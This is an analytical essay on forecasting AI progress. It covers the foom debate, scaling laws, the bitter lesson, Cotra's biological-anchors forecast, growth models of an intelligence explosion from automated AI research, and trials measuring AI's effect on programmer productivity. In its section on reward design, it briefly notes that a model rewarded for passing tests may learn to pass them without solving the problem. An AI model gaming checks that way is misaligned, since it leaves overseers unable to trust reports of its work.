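In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that the result favored his side of the debate with Hanson (MIRI was formerly the Singularity Institute). Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to prevent any one AI from racing ahead, but AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of accumulated Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected progress to need parts from many specialized firms, but one laboratory had succeeded with a single simple design. Within about two years, and without any AI redesigning itself, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

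He expected people to object that Go is a closed game in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that human players had the same rules and board, yet took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He wrote that the wider world might differ because its facts are slow to gather, but that people who rely on this should state it as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

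Hanson replied that he had never doubted fast progress in narrow areas, only that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as procedures for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another of them. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so its quality depends more on the details than on the overall design. He saw no reason to think that the next simple tool would make further ones unnecessary.

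AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because each took little time and losing did almost no harm, but nobody can practise running a hospital that way. Yudkowsky's evidence is therefore strong for subjects that a computer can simulate exactly, and much weaker for others. One commenter suggested that a better test of the two views would be whether AI systems keep gaining abilities for years without becoming more complicated.

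Language models have since come fairly close to meeting that test. A network that repeats one kind of layer can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, which Hanson's account made unlikely. Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had generalised faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. But language models gained this breadth by learning from huge amounts of human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without, and several companies have built models of similar ability.

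### Language models and a predictable curve

A language model trains on text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its error, called loss, measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute:

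loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

By this formula, ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11%, and a thousand times reduces it by about 29%. The gains are small, but they were regular over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could train several cheap models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. Lenat had no such curve to support his guess that Cyc would start to learn by itself at 50 million entries.

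The curve holds only if developers enlarge the model and its training data in suitable proportions. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that the usual proportions were wrong. Its model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but trained on over four times as much text, and it performed better for about the same compute. So although the returns from compute were predictable, there was still room for a better method, and people had to find it.

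Loss is also a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. A forecaster can't tell from an 11% fall in loss whether the next model will be able to debug a program or keep a company's accounts. To estimate a date for human-level AI from the curve, the forecaster also has to assume how much compute is enough.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described a pattern he saw across seventy years of research. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, while a research team's knowledge of chess or grammar grows slowly. Researchers keep building that knowledge into programs because it helps at once. But the program then stops improving, and its complexity makes it harder to use more computing power. Eventually a simpler method overtakes it by using far more computing power to search through possibilities or to learn. Sutton called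 the lesson bitter because researchers were attached to the approach that lost.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that relied on statistics and much more computation beat those that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

His history is accurate, but he chose the cases after the winners were known. A fair test would also count general methods that used a great deal of compute and still failed, and how long the successful ones took to work. A researcher who bet on many-layered neural networks in the 1980s was right, but had to wait more than twenty years. The lesson gives no way to tell whether a method needs more compute or is simply bad.

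The chess example also fits awkwardly into the dispute between hand-programmed and learned systems. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. Its victory shows the value of compute, but people had written its search procedure and most of the rules by which it judged a position, and Sutton acknowledges that learning played little part.

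The winning vision systems also relied on human knowledge. Sutton notes that modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small detector all over a picture, and a few similar assumptions. Krizhevsky and his colleagues considered such assumptions essential because even the full ImageNet collection of 15 million labelled pictures, from which the contest drew its own, could not specify the task completely. They wrote that the model also needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the missing data. That knowledge was about pictures in general rather than the appearance of particular things, such as leopards. The evidence supports a modest version of the lesson, which is that designers should build in broad assumptions that help a system learn and let it find the details.

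### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many developers cite the bitter lesson as a reason to build bigger language models. Sutton is less sure that these models are an example of it. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they clearly use massive computation, but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects that they will run out of human text and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them.

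Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model imitates what people say instead of finding out what happens. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a goal, so it can try an action, see the result and change its behavior. A language model in ordinary use gets no such correction, and its weights don't change after training ends. Sutton doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect the world.

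Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and then train it on experience. Models trained this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to calculation, whereas a machine has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He conceded that starting with human knowledge isn't wrong in principle, but said that in practice researchers who do so become committed to it and lose to those who don't.

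AlphaGo Master supports both views a little. It lost to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, as Sutton would expect, but only after it had far surpassed every human player. This matters for forecasts of human-level AI because a method that eventually loses to a better one may still reach that level first.

Later evidence is also mixed for Sutton. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found that progress on three had sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These language models write out intermediate steps, and developers train them more heavily by reinforcement learning. Their abilities jumped once and then improved about two to three times as fast as those of other models. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. As Sutton would predict, models gained most where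 they could try things and get clear feedback. But these models had begun by imitating human text, which he considers the wrong place to start.

Sutton, a leading critic of today's method, still expects to reach human-level AI by training, possibly soon. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that he has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build an agent that learns continuously and uses about 20 watts, as much power as a human brain. He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to the overview to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His planned agent would set itself smaller problems and learn to solve them, rather like Turing's child machine with less teaching. Sutton admits that he can't build the full design yet, and he thinks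 human-level AI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

### Cotra's forecast from compute

Once training had become the main route to human-level AI, forecasters needed to know how much compute it would take and when someone could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, addressed both questions in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Affordable human-level AI would almost certainly be transformative in this sense.

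Like Turing, who had started from the brain's memory, Cotra started from a biological quantity. She took the brain to do the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second, though the true figure could be many times higher or lower. She then considered several ways of estimating the compute needed to train a machine of comparable ability:

- **A human lifetime.** A person of about 32 has lived for a billion seconds, which gives 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. Cotra adjusted this upward because machines learn less efficiently than children.
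- **Evolution.** All the nervous systems in the history of animal life may have performed about 10^41 FLOP. Training might have to repeat that search.
- **A large neural network.** She imagined a network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain, or somewhat more, and extrapolated how many examples it would need from existing networks. The total depends heavily on how long each example lasts. A model can learn from a guessed word in a second, but may have to work for months to find out whether a research plan was good.
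- **The genome.** She also considered a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes of information.

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the neural network estimates, split among short, medium and long examples. The lifetime estimate got 5%, and the evolution and genome estimates got 10% each. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough.

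Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of US economic output.

Suppose training would have needed 10^31 FLOP with the methods of 2020, when a dollar bought very roughly 10^17. By 2035, six halvings would reduce the need to about 1.6 × 10^29, and a dollar would buy 64 times as much:

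1.6 × 10^29 FLOP ÷ 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar ≈ $25 billion

Developers would by then be willing to spend $32 billion, so 2035 is the first year the project is affordable. If the project needed ten thousand times as much compute, the same arithmetic gives about 2047, only twelve years later, because falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets multiply together. Cotra repeated this calculation for the whole range of possible requirements and got a median of about 2050.

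### How the forecast has fared

Her assumptions about hardware and spending have been fairly accurate. Together they implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the actual figure probably passed 10^26. Algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. She expected the computation required to halve every two to three years, which would have reduced it by a factor of 5 to 11 between 2019 and 2026, compared with the factor of 700 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for matching GPT-2. An extra hundredfold gain would bring her dates forward by about five years. But matching an old, small model may be easier than reaching the target she had in mind, so the correction could be smaller.

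In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI might transform the world by automating AI research, and that developers could train it for much of this work with fairly short examples. Later evidence supports that shift. By 2026, models trained with far less compute than most of her estimates required had proved new theorems, which can take a human months. But developers have also passed her lowest estimate, the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24, by a factor of at least a hundred without producing a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work, so that estimate was too low for the methods they had.

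Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the biological figures hardly matter, because brains and computers use calculation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also argued that a new algorithm could make the comparison worthless. Algorithms have since improved fast enough to give his objection some force. But Cotra's method stated its assumptions, so people can now see which ones failed, which they can't do with a survey answer of "2060".

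### What people still make by hand

People write less by hand for a learned system than for a hand-programmed one, and they write different things, but they still start by designing the architecture. Silver and colleagues tested their design choices separately and found that a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo's play, and that merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these gains are nearly four times the Elo gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

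People also wrote AlphaGo Zero's search procedure, without which its network was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo of 2015. The program learned without human games, but people supplied the exact rules of Go, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

Much of the work on data is choosing and altering it. The Toronto team cut smaller patches from each photograph and flipped them, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048. Without this, the network would have memorised its examples instead of learning from them. Developers of language models filter web pages, remove duplicates, decide how much program code to include, and pay specialists to write model answers.

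Developers also design the reward, which determines what the model learns to do. In Go, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. No such rule exists for scoring a polite and accurate answer to a medical question, so developers ask people to compare answers and train a second model to imitate their preferences. In programming, developers can reward code that passes tests, but a model may then learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, as Eurisko's heuristic H59 was credited with discoveries it had not made.

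Finally, engineers connect the trained model to ordinary software, such as search engines, calculators and programs that let it run code and see the result. In Epoch AI's study, progress sped up on every measure but one, which allowed models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions, though it also had little data from before 2024.

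Sutton gives this human labour more credit than most people do. He told Patel that nothing in the training procedure makes a network generalize well to new cases. When a network does generalize well, he said, it is because researchers kept adjusting the system until it did. If so, much of a learned system's success comes from gradual engineering, even though no engineer wrote down its knowledge.

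### Combining the two

Lenat came to favor combining Cyc with language models. In 2023, shortly before he died, he and Gary Marcus listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI would need, including explaining its reasoning and weighing arguments for and against a conclusion. They thought that Cyc had most of these abilities and language models lacked many of them, but that language models were far better at ordinary language. Cyc could check a model's statements for contradictions and generate true statements for it to train on. The model could translate English into Cyc's formal language and suggest new facts for people to approve.

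The weakness of this plan is that Cyc can reject a false claim only if someone has written relevant rules, and most questions about everyday life fall outside any set of rules people have written.

Mathematics doesn't have that problem, because every valid step follows from stated rules. A proof checker such as Lean is a conventional program that accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones. A trained model can propose thousands of proofs, most of them wrong, and the checker will reject the bad ones. Its verdicts can also serve as rewards for training the model. Volunteers have written a large library of definitions and theorems in Lean for such proofs to build on, so a hand-written store of knowledge has become useful to learned systems after all.

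Even in mathematics, the hand-written proof checker may not be needed. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, helped achieve a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated the problems for it. A year later, models working in ordinary English achieved gold-medal scores without a checker. Sutton could cite this as another example of his lesson. But finding a proof and verifying it are different tasks, and a checker still provides a certainty that a model's own judgment does not.

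Language models also write conventional programs. If someone asks one for a junk mail filter, it can produce a list of rules like the one Microsoft shipped with Outlook 2000. A programmer can read and change the model's rules, but no person wrote them. The filter doesn't fit either side of the old dispute, because it would show that the hand-programmers were right that explicit rules can do the job but wrong that people would have to supply them.

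Turing worried about the labour of writing a billion binary digits of program, which would take people 3,000 years of work. A model producing 75 words a second would write that much in a little over three days, although knowing which digits to write is as hard as ever.

Patel suggested that the bitter lesson might hold less well if AI systems do the research. Hand-made solutions lost because computing power grew quickly and the number of researchers didn't. With AI researchers, more computing power would mean more researchers, who could write the intricate, specialised programs that people never had time for. Sutton thought the question odd, since it assumes that human-level AI already exists. But he agreed that his lesson describes one period of history and need not apply to the next seventy years.

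Training made Yudkowsky's older idea of a seed AI harder to carry out. The seed AI would have read and rewritten its own source code. A trained model's abilities are spread across billions or trillions of weights that neither people nor models can simply read and edit. The model can still improve the much shorter program that trains its successor, but running that program at full scale takes time and an enormous number of chips.

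## When AI research done by AI would keep accelerating

Yudkowsky's *k*, the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible, determined whether self-improvement would fizzle out or explode, but nobody knew how to calculate it. Since 2023, economists and forecasters have replaced it with quantities that an AI company could measure, at least in principle. They disagree about the values, but they can now state what must be true for Good's argument to hold.

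### A growth model with AI researchers in it

Most of these models adapt a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it relates each year's improvement in algorithmic efficiency (A) to the number of researchers (L) and to the efficiency they have already reached:

improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ measures researchers' productivity. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers help. If it is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles progress, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero, a team of fixed size improves A by a smaller percentage every year. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

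Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If the systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort rises in proportion to A.

The simplest version sets λ to 1 and puts everything else into one number, r. Efficiency equals the total research effort so far (Q) raised to the power r:

A = Q^r

To double A, researchers must increase Q by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now at work, which halves the time:

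length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

The table works this out for three values of r, assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 6 months | 5 years |
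| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3 years |

With r at 1, efficiency grows at a steady rate forever. With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 55 months, as in Solomonoff's sum for computer speeds. Nobody expects that to happen, because r would fall as systems approached physical limits.

Good's explosion therefore requires r to be above 1. A forecaster would need to know r precisely, because raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 shortens the time in the table from twenty-seven years to three. Most estimates of r have errors much larger than 0.5.

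### Davidson's model of chips, money and software

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, covers the period before AI does all the research. It tracks the "effective compute" in the largest training run, which is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys and the dollars spent. An algorithm that halves the FLOP a developer needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

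Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20% of them. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he thought that two more increases of that size might be enough. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average, and extrapolating from that suggested a factor of only about 100. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times possible.

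He then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap. In his model, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings in software quality, and each doubling of spending on chip research produces about five doublings in FLOP per dollar. The chip figure matches the history that Thorstad cited, in which research grew 18-fold over 21 doublings.

Automation adds to this, because handing half of the research tasks to AI at least doubles the work done. AI systems would also do their half much faster than people had, so Davidson guessed that total work could rise to about eight times its original level before the tasks still done by people limited further gains.

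Using his best guess for every input, he found that crossing the gap would take about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 years with it. When he let the uncertain inputs vary, the median was about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. Most of the takeoffs shorter than a year occurred because the gap was small enough for a developer to cross largely by devoting more of the world's existing chips to one training run.

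Using Cotra's estimates of how much compute AGI would need, the model also put the median date at 2043 instead of 2053. Davidson attributed about six of those ten years to the work of earlier AI systems. But the model left out data and the delays in putting new systems to use. Even the 12-year figure, which assumes people do all the research, is a short time for such an enormous change.

### Estimating r

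In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson considered progress in software alone, supposing that AI did all AI research and the number of chips had stopped growing. Progress would then speed up only if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort, were above 1. They estimated r by comparing how fast efficiency had improved in several areas of software with how fast research inputs had grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range for r as 1 to 4.

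Other researchers have applied the same idea to individual fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three fields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
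| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The data behind them are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they defined the field too narrowly, the count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, while too broad a definition includes people who contributed little.

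In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly a fully automated field might accelerate. Across the three fields, λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01. When λ isn't 1, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, or 76% as long with these averages. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, research reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

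Much of that speed comes from the high value of λ, which implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that doubling the researchers can at most double progress. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. This would still be an intelligence explosion, so the conclusion depends less on λ than on r staying above 1 for that long and nothing else running short.

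### What could hold automated research back

These estimates measure the return to research labour, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. About 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips could run AI systems doing the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. If an organisation had that many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers might have to wait to test their ideas.

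How serious this would be depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If an idea needs a test one tenth the size of the company's largest training run, a better algorithm doesn't allow more tests, because each one still uses the same share of the chips. Software alone could not produce an explosion under those conditions, according to the limited data that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected in 2025. But developers already predict the loss of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might find ways to predict more. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on whether labour can replace experiments inconclusive.

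A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues raises a related doubt about the estimates of r. They retrained older language models with and without certain innovations to measure how much each had helped. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose value depends on the scale of training, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 came from changes that helped equally at every scale. One of the scale-dependent changes was the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which helps far more in large training runs than in small ones.

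If so, part of the apparent return to research came from combining research with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With compute fixed at 100 units, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation, that developers looked for methods suited to growing compute because they expected to have more of it every year. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for different methods.

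Retraining also takes time. A leading company's training run can last three months or more, and a better training method doesn't improve the AI systems doing the research until someone trains a model with it. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training or by training more efficiently, but there is no direct evidence of how much either could shorten it.

Ord shows how much this delay matters. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves one generation at a time. Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency, and that the first takes a year, the second six months, and the third and all later ones three months each. Growth would accelerate for 21 months and then stay at four doublings a year, a factor of 16. If each generation brought a larger gain than the last, growth would keep accelerating, but efficiency would still be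 finite on any given date. It could become infinite by some date only if the length of the generations shrank towards zero quickly enough.

The supply of new text is another possible limit. Chan and colleagues report that it is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In some subjects, models can generate their own practice data. For example, an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the resulting model is better, while in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow. So a shortage of data may restrict AI research less than it restricts what AI learns about the rest of the world.

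The hardest tasks to automate may be those that depend on judgement, such as deciding which of many plausible ideas is worth an expensive test. One small experiment, a single run on one task, suggests that agents run out of good ideas sooner than people do. The research organisation METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements for less, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

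AI could also cause a spurt of progress that soon ends. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AIs doing research can improve only the second. Even if they reduce the compute it needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Measurements taken during the spurt might still make the acceleration look self-sustaining.

### Three numbers that must multiply to more than one

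Cunningham and colleagues published the most complete attempt to measure the whole loop in September 2026. They draw it as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it helps to produce:

algorithmic efficiency → AI capability → new algorithmic improvements → algorithmic efficiency

Each arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. A second, shorter loop runs from efficiency straight to new improvements, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. In the model, progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

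Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that each 1% gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.35% (all figures here are invented). The longer loop then has a strength of 0.7 (2 × 0.35). If the shorter loop has a strength of 0.4, the total is 1.1. Each 1% rise in efficiency then raises the yearly improvement by 1.1%, so efficiency grows by a larger percentage every year. If the shorter loop had a strength of only 0.2, the total would be 0.9, and efficiency would grow by a smaller percentage every year.

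To use historical data, they rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term is the same as r. Efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the term is set to 1. Research inputs here include experimental chips as well as people.

For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with ten times as much compute have scored about 15 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect, an assumption that Gundlach's results call into question. The third term is about 6.5 in their units.

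The second term must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Over 15 points this compounds to roughly a tenfold gain, so making AI ten times as efficient must make research about ten times as productive. The simple doubling example has this condition built in, because research effort there rises in proportion to A.

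Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the engineers' answer was very likely too high, so the true average would be even lower.

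The latest return could be higher than that average. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the latest return would be about 19% per point, already above the threshold. Nobody has measured the return for each new model separately. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

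The threshold is also uncertain. Replacing the value of 1 with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models lowers the threshold to about 8%, so a return of 9% would exceed it. Using the chess estimate of 0.83 raises the threshold to nearly 19%.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the second term without asking engineers how productive they feel. Work that Epoch AI published in 2023 implies that one more point on the index has about the same effect as adding 15 to 30% more AI researchers of the old quality. The effect on a company's research as a whole depends on the share of its research budget spent on running those AI researchers. Even using the 30% figure, that share would have to be about half for each point to add 15% to the company's research. Companies don't publish the share, and the 2023 figures are old, but because the effect grows with the share,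 there is reason to expect the loop to strengthen as companies hand more work to AI.

Ord warns that whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole path of the returns, not on their value in one year. A measured total above 1 is therefore some evidence of a coming explosion, and a total below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

### More researchers or better ones

The simple model treats a better AI as if it were a larger number of AIs. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model, from October 2026, separates efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of compute produces on tasks AI can already do,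 from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

AI efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to continue. If only efficiency improves, the automated tasks need almost no resources, and the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and the smaller of the two must be above 1.

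The return on efficiency is the familiar r, based mainly on how efficiently models run rather than how efficiently they train. Tadepalli pooled four estimates and found that efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The four estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest is the part of Gundlach's total that doesn't depend on scale, which alone would put the return at about 0.1.

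He measured capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. If people did 50% of all research now, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. The resulting return on capability is 3.45.

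When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, and knowing its true rate of growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

The high figure for capability is somewhat suspect because it rests on 96 software and research tasks that METR chose for testing, and an AI company's actual work may include many more long projects. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, perhaps the most serious bottleneck. In the other direction, it treats the possibility of AI with far better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

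Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues address different questions, though Tadepalli's result may seem more favourable to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough now, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli calculates where recent trends would lead as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Both models could be right if research falls short of the threshold today and crosses it later.

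### Loops that run through chips and revenue

Most of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed. In practice, better AI brings in money that pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. In 2026, Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek worked out how to combine such loops when several technologies help improve one another.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises its own yearly progress by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Alone, each would slow down, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1%, the yearly progress of each rises by 1.1%, so together they accelerate. For larger and less symmetrical networks to accelerate, the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures how strongly the whole network adds to its own growth, must also be above 1.

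A software loop that is too weak by itself could therefore contribute to an acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that the 2026 analysis found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But factories and power stations take years to build, so an explosion that relied on both would probably be slower and easier for outsiders to see coming.

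Money can move faster within one company. A developer whose new model sells well can rent more chips within months, if any are available. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies have so far funded most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. The loop therefore depends partly on what investors expect and could weaken suddenly if they lost confidence. Local opposition to data centers could also weaken it.

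### Where the models agree

None of these models supports Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if AI took over every research task, progress could still slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew. Acceleration also doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks quickly enough.

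Acceleration also eventually stops in all the models. Ord expects rapid acceleration while machines replace people, then fast but steady growth once the generations can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau. Nobody knows how far above human ability that plateau would be.

Progress could still be fast if r were below the threshold. Suppose that r is 0.7, that efficiency doubles every six months under human researchers, and that full automation multiplies research effort by ten. The next doubling then takes about 18 days, and each later one takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. Even with this slowdown, the first eight doublings take about 17 months, compared with four years at the human researchers' pace.

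To narrow the estimates, researchers would need to know how fast efficiency is improving in the newest models, how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour, and how long each generation takes. Most of these figures exist only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

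## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

The growth models require an estimate of how much more research gets done when AI improves. The most direct way to get one is to time people doing similar work with and without AI.

### Timing programmers

METR ran a trial of AI's effect on programming speed between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Those tasks took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

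Because the tasks that got AI were chosen at random, the programmers can't have saved the harder ones for it. But people who already know their code well probably have less to gain from AI than most, and the tools have improved a lot since. The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast. That overestimate, by a factor of about 1.5, may matter more now than the slowdown.

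METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. AI probably helps those people most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. And some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

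The refusals suggest that the tools had become more useful, but they don't prove it, because the programmers in the first trial thought AI was helping them when it wasn't.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) asked the company to publish the survey question and say how long people spent answering it. The essay's rough guess was that AI let staff work about 1.55 times as fast. If Anthropic's engineers overestimated by the same factor as the programmers in METR's trial, the corrected figure would be about 2.7, though different people using different tools may misjudge by more or less.

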